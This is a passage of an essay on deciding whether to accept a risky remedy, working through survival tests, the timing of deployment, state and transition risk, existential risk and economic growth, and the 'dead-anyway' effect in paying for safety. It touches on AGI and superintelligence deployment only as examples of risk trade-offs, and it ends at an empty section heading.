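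Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) concluded in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that no single number can express how much risk is acceptable to a society. The answer depends on the available alternatives and on people's values and beliefs. They thought that the way people define the problem, including which options they consider, often determines the decision. A surgeon who offers only "operate or do nothing" makes her operation look better than it is. A critic can also mislead the patient by comparing the operation with a safer treatment that nobody can provide in time.

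Sometimes the patient can have both treatments. If the milder one works independently of the operation, it reduces her removable risk from 50 percent to 40 percent. The limit on the operation's added risk is then about 21 percent, and an added risk of 20 percent falls just within it. With both treatments, her chance of survival is 60.2 percent, slightly better than with the milder treatment alone. This result is fragile, because if both treatments tend to cure the same people, the operation helps less and is no longer worth its risk. The patient therefore needs to know whether the milder treatment would replace the operation or could come before it.

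### When more than survival matters

Survival is a crude measure, since a remedy might make life much better or fail in a way that is worse than the original disaster. Let the original disaster count as 0 and ordinary survival as 1. Let success count as *G*, and let a disaster caused by the remedy count as −*F*. The expected value of the remedy is then

−*rF* + (1 − *r*)(*sG* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)).

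Doing nothing still has an expected value of 1 − *b*, so the remedy is better when

*r* < *s*(*G* − 1 + *b*) / (*sG* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*) + *F*).

If *G* is 1 and *F* is 0, this test is the same as the survival test. With a removable risk of 50 percent and a 40 percent chance of success, the limit on added risk is then 29 percent. If success is worth twice as much as ordinary survival (*G* = 2, *F* = 0), the limit rises to 55 percent. If success is worth the same as ordinary survival but a failed remedy is as far below the original disaster as survival is above it (*G* = 1, *F* = 1), the limit falls to 12 percent.

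When success is worth twice as much as survival and failure is no worse than the original disaster, the limit on acceptable risk is still 29 percent for a patient who isn't in any danger. It may be reasonable for her to gamble on a better life, but precaution gives her no reason to do so. Anyone who defends a risky remedy should therefore separate the danger it removes from any further benefit it offers.

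People also disagree about how bad a given harm is. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the harm from treatment by a weight that the patient chooses. Suppose an anticoagulant prevents 80 percent of clots and causes serious bleeding in 2 percent of patients. A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take it if her risk of a clot is above 2.5 percent. If she thinks a bleed is twice as bad, her threshold is 5 percent. A patient with a 3 percent risk should therefore take the drug only if she gives bleeding the lower weight.

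A remedy that can't kill the patient can also lower her chance of survival, if its failure rules out a later cure. Suppose she has a 50 percent risk of dying from the disease, but in half of the cases where she would die, a reliable cure arrives in time. Her chance of survival without the operation is then 75 percent. Now suppose that the operation is safe and works 40 percent of the time, but that a failed attempt makes the later cure impossible. Her chance of survival with the operation is 70 percent: 40 percent from success, and 30 percent from cases where it fails but she survives anyway.

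In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, the essayist Brian Tomasik argues that people should compare the expected harm from acting and from not acting, instead of presuming that acting is the harmful choice. He still recommends going slowly with molecular nanotechnology, because a failure could do lasting damage, and there is no hurry if people can have the technology for billions of years once it works.

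*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes a similar argument against people who want to develop AI quickly for its benefits. They complain that humanity loses a galaxy it might have settled with each year of delay, but it would lose all of them if it went extinct. The paper therefore recommends developing AI slowly until the risk of extinction is negligible, for example below 0.001 percent per century. This is a strong argument if delay is fairly safe. But 0.001 percent would be far too strict as a limit for every remedy, because it would forbid a treatment that added a 1 percent risk but was certain to remove a 50 percent one.

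### Baum's "great downside dilemma"

*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes the same choice for humanity as a whole. In a "great downside dilemma", humanity must decide whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it succeeded, but could destroy civilization if it failed.

He begins with a game of Russian roulette for a million dollars. He guesses that most of his readers would refuse to play, but that someone poor and seriously ill might accept. The cancellation result helps show which of these circumstances are good reasons to play. With one bullet in six chambers, the player has a five-in-six chance of survival, so playing is worthwhile only if the money makes each remaining year at least 20 percent more valuable. That is true whether she has two years left or forty. Having little time left is not in itself a reason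 to play, although a million dollars provides more per year over two years than over forty. Being poor is a reason, because the money would do more for her, and being ill is a reason if the money would buy a cure.

Baum's two historical examples are different because neither gamble removed a threat to humanity's survival. In 1945, some American physicists worried that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. They thought the chance was exceptionally small, but they still wrote in their report that further work on the subject was "highly desirable". The war did not threaten everyone on Earth, so the acceptable added risk under the survival test was zero. The case for going ahead rested on the lives that a quick end to the war might save and on the physicists' confidence in their calculations. In 1974, astronomers at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico, who weren't trying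 to escape any danger, sent a radio message towards stars 25,000 light years away without knowing whether anyone who received it would be friendly.

Baum imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that is intelligent across a wide range of subjects, with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and a 50 percent chance of doubling the human population without lowering anyone's quality of life. Launching it would not change the expected population. If the AGI could make the population a thousand times larger, launching it would raise the expected population even with a 99.8 percent chance of killing everyone. Baum leaves open whether humanity should accept such terms, but this result is a good reason to doubt that expected population is the right measure.

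In the other example, an AGI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but humanity has a 60 percent chance of dying out from something else if nobody builds it. Launching it would raise the chance of survival from 40 percent to 50 percent if a successful AGI removed every other threat. But if the 60 percent combined a 30 percent risk that the AGI could remove with an independent 43 percent risk that it could not, launching it would reduce the chance of survival from 40 percent to 29 percent.

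*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a superintelligence that shared human goals would probably help humanity survive other dangerous technologies. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, in *The Precipice*, of the risk of existential catastrophe this century: 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers of human origin and 1 in 50 from other such dangers. If these risks are independent, the total risk is about 8 percent. Building a superintelligence that was certain to remove all of them would then reduce overall risk only if it added less than about 8 percent itself. The estimates are very uncertain, and the paper warns that hurrying to build superintelligence before the other dangers arrive would leave less time to make it safe.

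Stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, raises a different problem. Baum worries about a "double catastrophe", in which a war or pandemic stops people from replacing the particles and temperatures rise rapidly just when the survivors are weakest. The risk of war exists with or without geoengineering, but it doesn't cancel out of the comparison, because geoengineering would make war more dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that geoengineering raised the risk of war destroying civilization from 10 percent to 30 percent. The chance of surviving that danger would fall from 90 percent to 70 percent, which is equivalent to adding a separate risk of 22 percent.

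Baum thinks nobody can yet say whether to use geoengineering. But if civilization could endure the worst of ordinary warming and would collapse if geoengineering suddenly stopped, he suggests it may be best to abstain, no matter how painful the warming or how unlikely the sudden stop. The survival test gives the same answer, because warming would pose no risk of collapse for geoengineering to remove. The conclusion is less convincing if suffering also counts, because people would have to accept any amount of it to avoid a tiny chance of collapse.

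His main recommendations are more practical. People need to learn how likely these technologies are to fail, how bad failure would be and what would happen without them. They also need institutions that can stop bad risks, which means involving scientists, engineers and regulators and cooperating internationally. And they can keep humanity out of desperate circumstances by cutting emissions, reducing poverty and promoting peace. If such safe measures reduced a removable risk from 50 percent to 25 percent, the limit on added risk for a remedy with a 40 percent chance of success would fall from 29 percent to 12 percent.

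Baum also recommends looking for technologies that could reduce catastrophic risk without creating a new one. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes a similar policy, differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Some of Baum's examples could help much sooner than others. Bicycles, solar power and more efficient machines already exist, and many of them also save money or improve health. Fusion power could provide abundant clean energy, but when Baum was writing, a leading American experiment used about 100 times as much energy as it produced. Self-sufficient space colonies would protect humanity against the destruction of the Earth, but he thinks they are still too expensive to justify investment and that refuges on Earth would give better protection for the money. Fusion and space colonies may be worth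 pursuing in the long run, but they can't replace a risky remedy for a danger that will arrive before they do.

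## How long should one wait for the remedy to become safer?

The survival test compares using a remedy now with never using it. Many patients can also wait while surgeons get better at the operation. A later operation is safer, but the disease may kill the patient first.

### State risk and transition risk

A *state risk* builds up for as long as someone stays in a dangerous situation, while a *transition risk* comes from leaving it. The patient's disease is a state risk and her operation is a transition risk. According to the online reference entry *State vs. step risk*, which calls transition risk "step risk", the philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid hitting the Earth, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could.

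State risks give people a reason to act soon. Transition risks give them no general reason to hurry or delay, because putting off an operation makes it safer only if someone uses the time to improve it.

The entry treats most natural dangers as state risks, and AI as perhaps the clearest transition risk. Some dangers are both. Inventing nuclear weapons was a single step, but the weapons have threatened people every year since. A remedy could also create a lasting danger, in which case an estimate of its risk that covered only the moment of use would be too low.

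### When to stop waiting

A simple model, which people have used to study when to deploy a superintelligent AI, shows how to weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of acting. In the model, the remedy either removes the danger for good or causes the disaster, so the chance of success *s* is 1, and the only aim is to reach safety.

Let λ be the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per year given survival so far, and let *r*(*t*) be the added risk if people use the remedy at time *t*. To reach safety, they have to survive until *t*, and then the remedy has to work. If *S*(*t*) is the chance of surviving until *t*, the chance of reaching safety is

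*S*(*t*) × (1 − *r*(*t*)).

Waiting a little longer reduces the first factor at the proportional rate λ and increases the second at a proportional rate equal to the yearly fall in *r* divided by 1 − *r*. Waiting therefore helps as long as the chance of success is growing at a proportional rate greater than λ. For example, if another year would raise the chance of success from 80 to 84 percent, a proportional gain of 5 percent, the wait is worthwhile if the danger during that year is less than about 5 percent.

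To get a definite answer, suppose the added risk falls exponentially at a rate *k*. The yearly fall in *r* is then *kr*, and the best time to act is when *kr* / (1 − *r*) equals λ. Solving for *r* gives the highest added risk worth accepting:

*r* = λ / (λ + *k*).

If the remedy's risk falls by 10 percent a year, this limit is about 1 percent when the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, 9 percent when it is 1 percent, and 50 percent when it is 10 percent. The remedy's starting risk affects how long people have to wait, but not the limit.

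If a remedy adds a 30 percent risk today, the hazard rate is 1 percent a year and *k* is 10 percent, then the limit is 9 percent. The remedy's added risk falls to that limit after about 12 years.

| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait | Added risk at that time | Chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 95% | 18% | 78% |
| 12 | 89% | 9% | 81% |
| 20 | 82% | 4% | 79% |
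| 30 | 74% | 1.5% | 73% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.2% | 61% |

Waiting 12 years raises the chance of reaching safety from 70 to about 81 percent. After that, the remedy keeps getting safer, but each further year of waiting adds more risk than it removes. Any wait between 8 and 17 years gives about 80 percent, so the date doesn't need to be exact. However, waiting 50 years for a nearly perfect remedy is worse than using the dangerous one today.

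These results depend heavily on the hazard rate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce the risk from AI by about 1 percent and add only 0.0001 percent of natural risk. It also cites Toby Ord's estimate that nuclear war has about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, or roughly 0.001 percent a year. With a *k* of 10 percent, that hazard rate would justify an added risk of only 0.01 percent. Ord's larger estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-caused dangers come to about 8 percent over the century. If that risk were spread evenly over the years, the justified added risk would still be a little under 1 percent.

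They depend just as much on *k*. If the remedy has stopped improving, *k* is zero and there is no reason to wait, however dangerous the remedy is. People who argue for delay therefore need to explain what will make the remedy safer in the meantime. This may be difficult if the improvement comes from experience. Surgeons, for example, learn partly by operating, so they will learn less if every patient waits for someone else to go first.

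The rule can also give the wrong answer when progress is uneven. Suppose the remedy will stay at a 30 percent risk for ten years, and then a new technique will cut the risk to 2 percent. With a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, waiting for it gives an 89 percent chance of safety, compared with 70 percent today. But a patient who looked only at the current rate of improvement, which is zero, would have the operation now. She needs to compare all the dates, including distant ones.

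### Is every remedy eventually worth trying?

In the model, if the hazard rate never falls below some positive level, the chance of surviving without a remedy approaches zero over time. At 1 percent a year, it is 37 percent after one century and less than 1 percent after five. Any remedy with some fixed chance of working is therefore better than never acting, even if it would probably cause the disaster. This is equivalent to extending the period in the survival test until the removable background risk *b* is 100 percent, when any added risk short of certain disaster passes the test.

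There is also a limit on how long people should wait, because their chance of reaching safety can never be higher than their chance of surviving the wait. If a remedy has a 70 percent chance of working today and the hazard rate is 1 percent a year, waiting more than 36 years is worse than acting now, no matter how quickly the remedy improves.

The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the danger will continue forever unless the remedy removes it. If the danger declines by itself, the conclusion may not follow. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1 percent a year and falls by 5 percent of its value each year. The total chance of disaster over all future time is then only about 18 percent. A remedy with a constant added risk of 30 percent would never be worth using, and the case for it would weaken every year.

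A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* doubted models in which danger stays constant when technology stops advancing. The commenter expected the danger to drop to almost nothing if growth halted for 1,000 years, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. That seems too optimistic about the weapons people already have, but people would plausibly get better at living with a fixed set of dangers.

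People may also be able to make the wait safer by other means, which can achieve much more than choosing the right moment to act. If ordinary safety measures cut the hazard rate in the earlier example from 1 percent to 0.1 percent a year, the limit on added risk would fall from 9 percent to 1 percent. The best wait would increase from 12 years to about 34, and the chance of reaching safety would rise from 81 to 96 percent.

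Finally, some danger may persist after the remedy succeeds. If a remedy only halves the hazard rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, complete safety is never reached. It then makes more sense to compare expected survival times, which are 100 years without the remedy and 200 years if it works. If failure means immediate disaster, the remedy is worth using only when it has more than a 50 percent chance of working. A remedy that failed 60 percent of the time would never be worth using, even after centuries at the same level of danger.

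Medical patients are always in this position, because a cured patient will still die of something eventually. The model also leaves out the value patients place on the years they live while waiting. A woman with a 1 percent yearly risk from her disease would be foolish to accept an operation that killed 99 percent of patients, however long she had been ill.

### Acting for oneself

So far, the hazard rate has measured the danger to everyone who would bear the remedy's risk. A government deciding whether to deploy a superintelligent AI may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. It faces every danger that would destroy humanity, and also the danger of invasion or defeat in a war that the rest of the world would survive. Its hazard rate is therefore higher, so it will accept more added risk.

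Suppose humanity's hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, the government's is 1 percent, and the risk from deploying the AI falls by 10 percent a year. The best policy for humanity is to wait until that risk is 1 percent, but the government will deploy the AI at 9 percent. If the government expects war and puts its own hazard rate at 10 percent, it will deploy at 50 percent, exposing everyone on Earth to a risk that makes sense only for the government.

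This can make safety research backfire. If a newly published technique cut the risk from 12 percent to 5 percent, the selfish government would go ahead immediately, while someone acting for all of humanity would continue to wait. But publication does harm only if the government would otherwise have held off for long enough. If the risk would have fallen to 9 percent within three years anyway, the government would have deployed the system then, so publishing the technique would make it deploy sooner but at a lower risk. Publication is more dangerous when a more careful group could have finished the work first.

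Competition adds another reason to act early. Standard theories of investment predict that people will delay a major commitment when its results are very uncertain. But Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, observes that the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI even though they acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe. He models this as a race in which each side tries to act before the other. A country in such a race may not be able to wait for a safer system, because its rival may act in the meantime.

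Even a successful slowdown may delay AI development by less than people expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models AI capability as depending on how much research capacity developers have and what share of it they use. If that capacity doubles every year and developers halve the share they use, they are never more than one year behind where they would have been. To delay a distant milestone by more than a year, they would have to cut the share further or slow the growth of capacity.

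### Passing quickly through danger

The choice is more complicated when the remedy is technological progress as a whole, which creates new dangers as well as removing old ones. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly risk of a human-made existential catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. The chance of avoiding one depends on this yearly risk added up over time.

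Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology where the hazard rate is 1 percent a year. At the current pace, passing through takes 50 years, and humanity has a 61 percent chance of surviving. At twice the pace, it takes 25 years, and the chance of survival is 78 percent. The hazard rate is the same in both cases, but faster progress halves the time people are exposed to it.

Faster progress can reduce the total risk of catastrophe even if it increases the danger at first by bringing risky technologies forward. People living through the increase might reasonably think that acceleration was making them less safe, but they would leave the dangerous period sooner. If later technology never becomes safe enough for the total risk to be finite, catastrophe is certain anyway, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. Stopping all progress at a dangerous level, however, makes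 catastrophe certain even if further progress could have prevented it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to being sent back to the world of 1924. The yearly risk may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

The argument assumes that all technologies and protective measures speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures arrive on a fixed schedule and only the dangerous technology accelerates. Total risk can then go from finite to infinite, which reduces humanity's chance of long-term survival to zero. It therefore matters a great deal whether vaccines or the tools for engineering viruses are being sped up.

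Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model gives no reason to think the danger will ever decline, so they add a planner who can sacrifice some consumption for safety. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. They may therefore tolerate rising risks while they are poor and spend heavily on safety once they are rich. The hazard rate then rises before it falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the model, long-term survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people become richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the economic evidence supports this condition.

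Faster growth now has two benefits, because it shortens the dangerous period and makes people willing to pay for safety sooner. The effect is modest in the main numerical example, where the current hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump carried an added risk of more than about 1.1 percent, it would reduce the chance of survival.

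That added risk is a transition risk, which comes from developing technologies rather than from having them. The case for speed is much less clear for this kind of risk. If ten experiments each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving all ten, whether they take ten years or five. But if hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, it reduces the chance of survival. For example, if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, the total risk doubles even though the experiments take half as long.

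When all the risk comes from experiments, the safest course is not to do them. Speed can still help if people are going to do them anyway, especially when the same precautions protect against several experiments at once. For example, monitoring sewage for new viruses can protect against all the biological experiments under way, but a laboratory's safety equipment protects only against experiments done there.

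Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), overstates this result when it uses it to argue against slowing down, claiming that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". The safest growth rate could be positive and still lower than the current one, and the newsletter itself quotes a passage stating that faster growth can increase transition risk. The 2024 version of the paper also explicitly leaves room for strict regulation of dangerous technologies, since one of the main ways growth improves safety is by getting people to accept such regulation sooner.

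A commenter in the online discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raises another objection. If current risk is low and a very dangerous period lies ahead, stopping may be better than moving towards the peak in risk. Suppose humanity could either stay at a 0.01 percent risk of extinction a year, or pass through a period with a 30 percent chance of extinction and then be permanently safe. Staying gives it an expected 10,000 years. Passing through gives it a 70 percent chance of an unlimited future, but a much higher chance of extinction within the next few centuries. Someone who cares only about permanent survival should go ahead, but someone who cares mostly about people alive today and their grandchildren should stay. The commenter adds that people could also lower the peak by spending more on safety without changing the rate of growth.

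### How long would safety last?

A remedy that leads to permanent safety may justify a very large risk. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, doubts that permanent safety is likely. He starts with a model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *q*. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

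*v*(1 − *q*) / *q*.

The future is worth four times as much as one century if the risk is 20 percent a century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose people can halve the risk for this century only. If it falls from 20 to 10 percent, the value of the future rises from 4*v* to 4.5*v*. If it falls from 2 to 1 percent, the value rises from 49*v* to 49.5*v*. The gain is half a century's value in both cases. Halving a higher risk removes more danger, but humanity probably won't last as long afterwards, and the two effects cancel. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's value.

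Thorstad writes about the value of reducing risk, not about remedies that might cause a catastrophe, but his model shows how much depends on what happens after a remedy succeeds. The table assumes a background risk of 20 percent a century and a remedy that either works or causes immediate extinction.

| Effect of success | Value of the future after success | Limit on added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the risk for this century only | 5*v* | 20% |
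| Halves the risk in every century | 9*v* | 56% |
| Cuts the risk to 0.1% in every century | 999*v* | 99.6% |

If the danger returns next century, the highest acceptable risk from the remedy is 20 percent, as in the survival test. A remedy that will almost certainly kill everyone is reasonable by expected value only if it would bring lasting and almost complete safety if it works.

Thorstad calls the belief that such safety is coming the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If so, reducing risk today could be extremely valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose people can cut this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent. If the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 percent a century,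 the cut is worth 160 centuries of human survival. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the cut is worth only three, because humanity probably won't survive long enough to benefit from the safe period. If the danger lasts two centuries but then falls only to 1 percent a century, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a safe period weak. People who think current risk is high generally blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they give too little detail about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. Greater international unity would help governments take account of everyone on Earth, but even for a country with only 5 percent of the world's population, this could make existential risk at most about twenty times more important. The effect would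 be smaller for China and India, which each have over 15 percent. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a safe period, but he criticises an earlier version by Aschenbrenner for assuming that danger comes from consumption. The risks that worry people most come from technology, and safety technology can also be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids, for instance, could direct one towards the Earth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, in which technology drives the risk, avoids this criticism. Thorstad's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others, and governments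 may spend far too little on it even when they are rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks. In the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of a later version of the paper, one reader objected that this argument is the main reason people believe in a safe period. Another replied that expecting AI to keep every risk close to zero forever is wishful thinking. The computer engineer Wei Dai questioned the opposite assumption, that a risk of 10 percent a century could continue indefinitely. He argued that once people had invented nearly everything they could, new technology would no longer surprise them and they could build defences against every known danger. A high risk would then persist only if some threat had no affordable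 defence. His argument is a good reason not to assume that risk will stay constant, but it doesn't show that humanity will survive long enough to reach that point or agree to build the defences.

Even a small chance of lasting safety can dominate the calculation. Suppose a successful remedy had a 10 percent chance of permanently cutting the risk to 0.1 percent a century, and otherwise left it at 20 percent. The future after success would still be worth about 103 centuries on average, and the limit on added risk would be 96 percent. Nearly all of that value comes from the 10 percent chance, so if the true chance were zero, the remedy would not be worth any added risk.

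## Does an added risk matter less when death is already likely?

The survival test doesn't directly support the feeling that a patient who will probably die anyway has little to lose by taking one more risk, because a danger that the remedy can't remove cancels out of the comparison. But such a danger can still change how much she should pay for safety and how careful she should be with other things she values.

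### Two bullets or one?

Suppose kidnappers force a woman to play one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun. In one version, the gun holds two bullets and she can pay to have both removed. In the other, it holds four bullets and she can pay to have one removed. In which version should she pay more?

The economist Steve Landsburg put this question to the readers of his blog in The Big Questions' *Another Rationality Test*, drawing on ideas from the economist Richard Zeckhauser and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. He reports that almost everyone would pay more to remove both of two bullets. This is his impression rather than the result of a survey, but it was his own first answer too. He argues that she should pay the same in both cases, provided that she has no heirs she cares about, so that money is worth nothing to her once she is dead. His argument compares four situations:

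- A: A six-chamber gun holds two bullets, and she can pay to remove both.
- B: A three-chamber gun holds one bullet, and she can pay to remove it.
- C: There is a 50 percent chance that the kidnappers will simply shoot her. Otherwise she will play with the gun in B, and she can pay to remove its bullet.
- D: A six-chamber gun holds four bullets, and she can pay to remove one.

A and B are the same offer, since each completely removes a one-in-three chance of death. C should be worth as much as B, because if the kidnappers shoot her, it makes no difference to her whether she paid. She only needs to consider the case where they don't, which is the same as B. D is equivalent to C, because the three bullets that aren't for sale kill her half the time, and the rest of the time she faces three chambers with one bullet among them. So she should be willing to pay the same amount for A and D.

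Let *v*(*w*) be the value of being alive with wealth *w*, and let death count as 0. With two bullets, paying *m* is worthwhile if *v*(*w* − *m*) is more than two-thirds of *v*(*w*). With four bullets, half of *v*(*w* − *m*) must be more than a third of *v*(*w*), which is the same condition. Both payments multiply her chance of survival by 1.5, from two-thirds to 1 or from one-third to one-half.

One of the blog's commenters calculated that removing both bullets should be worth twice as much as the other offer, because it removes a one-in-three chance of death rather than one in six. Landsburg found that the commenter had wrongly subtracted the whole payment from the value of playing with three bullets, although half the time the player would be dead and wouldn't miss the money. The calculation would be right if the player's money mattered just as much after her death, for instance because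 it would go to her children.

Another commenter asked whether the same reasoning would work if the kidnappers might let her go. It would not, because she can ignore only the outcomes in which the payment makes no difference to her. If there were a 50 percent chance of release instead of execution, she would sometimes walk free with less money than she could have had, so she should offer less than in B.

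Landsburg's argument relies on a standard axiom of decision theory, under which a choice between two options shouldn't depend on the chance that something else will happen regardless of the choice. People who reject that axiom can keep their first answer. Landsburg mostly thinks the first answer is a mistake, and he seems to be right for someone who has no use for money after death.

### The dead-anyway effect

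Pratt and Zeckhauser's *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (1996) builds a general theory on the same idea, which they call the "dead-anyway" effect. When death is likely, a person gives up money more easily because she probably won't live to enjoy it. Someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly everything she has on a small chance of a cure.

In one of their examples, a person with 50 units of wealth would pay 15.7 of them to cut her risk of death from 25 percent to 18.75 percent. The same formula gives about 31 units for an equally large cut starting from 90 percent.

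People's intuitions can be the opposite. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discussed a version of the roulette problem that compares removing the only bullet with removing one of four. People value removing the only bullet more. Yet that multiplies the chance of survival by 1.2, while removing one of four multiplies it by 1.5, so someone with no heirs should pay more to remove one of four. Pratt and Zeckhauser mention a "certainty effect" here, a tendency to put extra value on changes that make something certain.

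The amount a person will pay also depends on how much money she has left. If she has to buy a large reduction in risk by herself, she becomes poorer as she pays, and each further dollar is harder to give up. The neighbors of a toxic waste dump might together pay $1 million to prevent a tenth of a death on average, but few individuals would pay that much to eliminate a one-in-ten risk of their own death. This "high-payment" effect can be larger or smaller than the dead-anyway effect, which tends to be larger when the initial risk is high and the reduction is small.

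A high-risk patient's willingness to spend more on her own survival does not make saving her worth more to society. She spends freely partly because money has lost its value to her, but the taxpayers who fund a public hospital still value theirs. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore ask what people would agree to before they knew which of them would be in danger. If everyone had the same wealth and could expect equally long and good lives if saved, people would want each dollar to prevent as many deaths as possible. Cutting one person's risk from 90 percent to 80 percent would then justify the same public spending as cutting another's from 10 percent to zero.

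The effect also depends on what happens to money when its owner dies. A woman with no heirs could put her savings into an annuity fund that pays only its surviving members. If half the members die, each survivor gets back twice what she put in. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, show that with a perfect market in such contracts, she would still pay more for safety when her risk was higher, but for a different reason. A high risk of death makes annuities cheap, so she will be richer if she survives, and each dollar will matter less to her. Unlike the dead-anyway effect, this income effect requires her to be risk-averse about money.

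The result can reverse if she has heirs. Suppose she supports a family on her salary, has few savings and can't buy life insurance. Her salary would stop when she died, so a dollar might be worth more to her family after her death than to her while she is alive. The more likely she is to die, the more she should want to keep her savings for them, and the less she should pay for her own safety. Breyer and Felder call this the "constrained-bequest" effect, and they show that the result can reverse even with perfect insurance if she wants to leave more than she owns.

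The evidence on how people behave is mixed. Breyer and Felder cite a questionnaire study by Smith and Desvousges in which people usually offered more for a reduction in risk when their initial risk was smaller. In a large panel study, Breyer and Grabka tested whether money matters less to older people and those recently in hospital, and found no significant effect. Perhaps many people do care what happens to their money after they die, or perhaps they make the mistake Landsburg describes.

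### Adding a danger instead of removing one

The same reasoning applies when someone accepts a new danger. If her background risk of death is *b*, and she takes an independent added risk *r* that doesn't reduce it, her chance of survival falls from 1 − *b* to (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*). The drop is (1 − *b*)*r*, which is less than *r* because the new danger does no harm in cases where she would have died anyway.

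| Background risk | Survival without the added risk | Survival with an added risk of 10% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 1 point |

If an action adds an independent 10% risk of death, the person who takes it loses a tenth of her chance of survival, whatever the background risk. The higher the background risk, the fewer percentage points she loses. Whether the added risk matters less to her depends on what she gets in return.

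If a reward is useful only while the person is alive, the background risk doesn't affect whether she should take an added risk to get it. Suppose a healthy woman with no heirs would refuse $50,000 to take a 10 percent risk of death. She should also refuse it when she has a 90 percent chance of dying of something else, because she will probably not live to spend the money.

But suppose the reward comes whether she lives or dies, like a payment to her children or a medical discovery that helps other patients. She should then compare its value with (1 − *b*)*r* times the value of her life. With a 90 percent background risk, she could accept ten times as much added risk for the same reward as she could if she were healthy. This is the case in which a dying person does have less to lose, but the dead-anyway effect disappears here because it assumes that money is worth less to her after death.

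This depends on the added risk being independent of the existing one. Suppose the captive already faces four bullets in six chambers, which gives her a one-in-three chance of survival. If the kidnappers make her play a second round with another gun that holds one bullet, her chance falls to 5 in 18, a loss of about 6 percentage points. If they instead put the extra bullet into one of the first gun's two empty chambers, her chance falls to one in six, a loss of about 17 points. A treatment that mainly endangers patients who would otherwise have recovered is like the extra bullet in the first gun, so a high background risk does not reduce the danger it adds.

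### Background risk to money

Unlike death, a financial loss is something people have to live with. In 1996, the economists Christian Gollier and John Pratt (who also described the dead-anyway effect) introduced the term "risk vulnerability". A risk-vulnerable person becomes more cautious about one gamble when she also faces a separate risk to her wealth that, on average, brings no gain.

Suppose a woman has $100,000, and doubling her money is worth the same to her however much she starts with. She will take an even chance of losing $10,000 only if she could otherwise win at least $11,100. Now suppose she also faces an independent even chance of gaining or losing $80,000. She should then insist on a prize of at least $18,400, because if she loses the larger gamble she will have only $20,000, and losing another $10,000 would take half of it.

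Not everyone with a consistent attitude to risk is risk vulnerable. Some people are equally willing to take a given gamble however rich they are, and they would ignore the independent risk. But most of us are more willing to risk $10,000 when we are rich than when we are poor, and risk vulnerability is a natural extension of this tendency.

A serious illness often brings both kinds of background risk. For a patient with no heirs, the chance of dying makes money less valuable, but the chance of surviving with a disability and no salary makes it more valuable. Her high risk of death is therefore not enough reason by itself for her to gamble with her savings.

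### When background uncertainty favors the gamble

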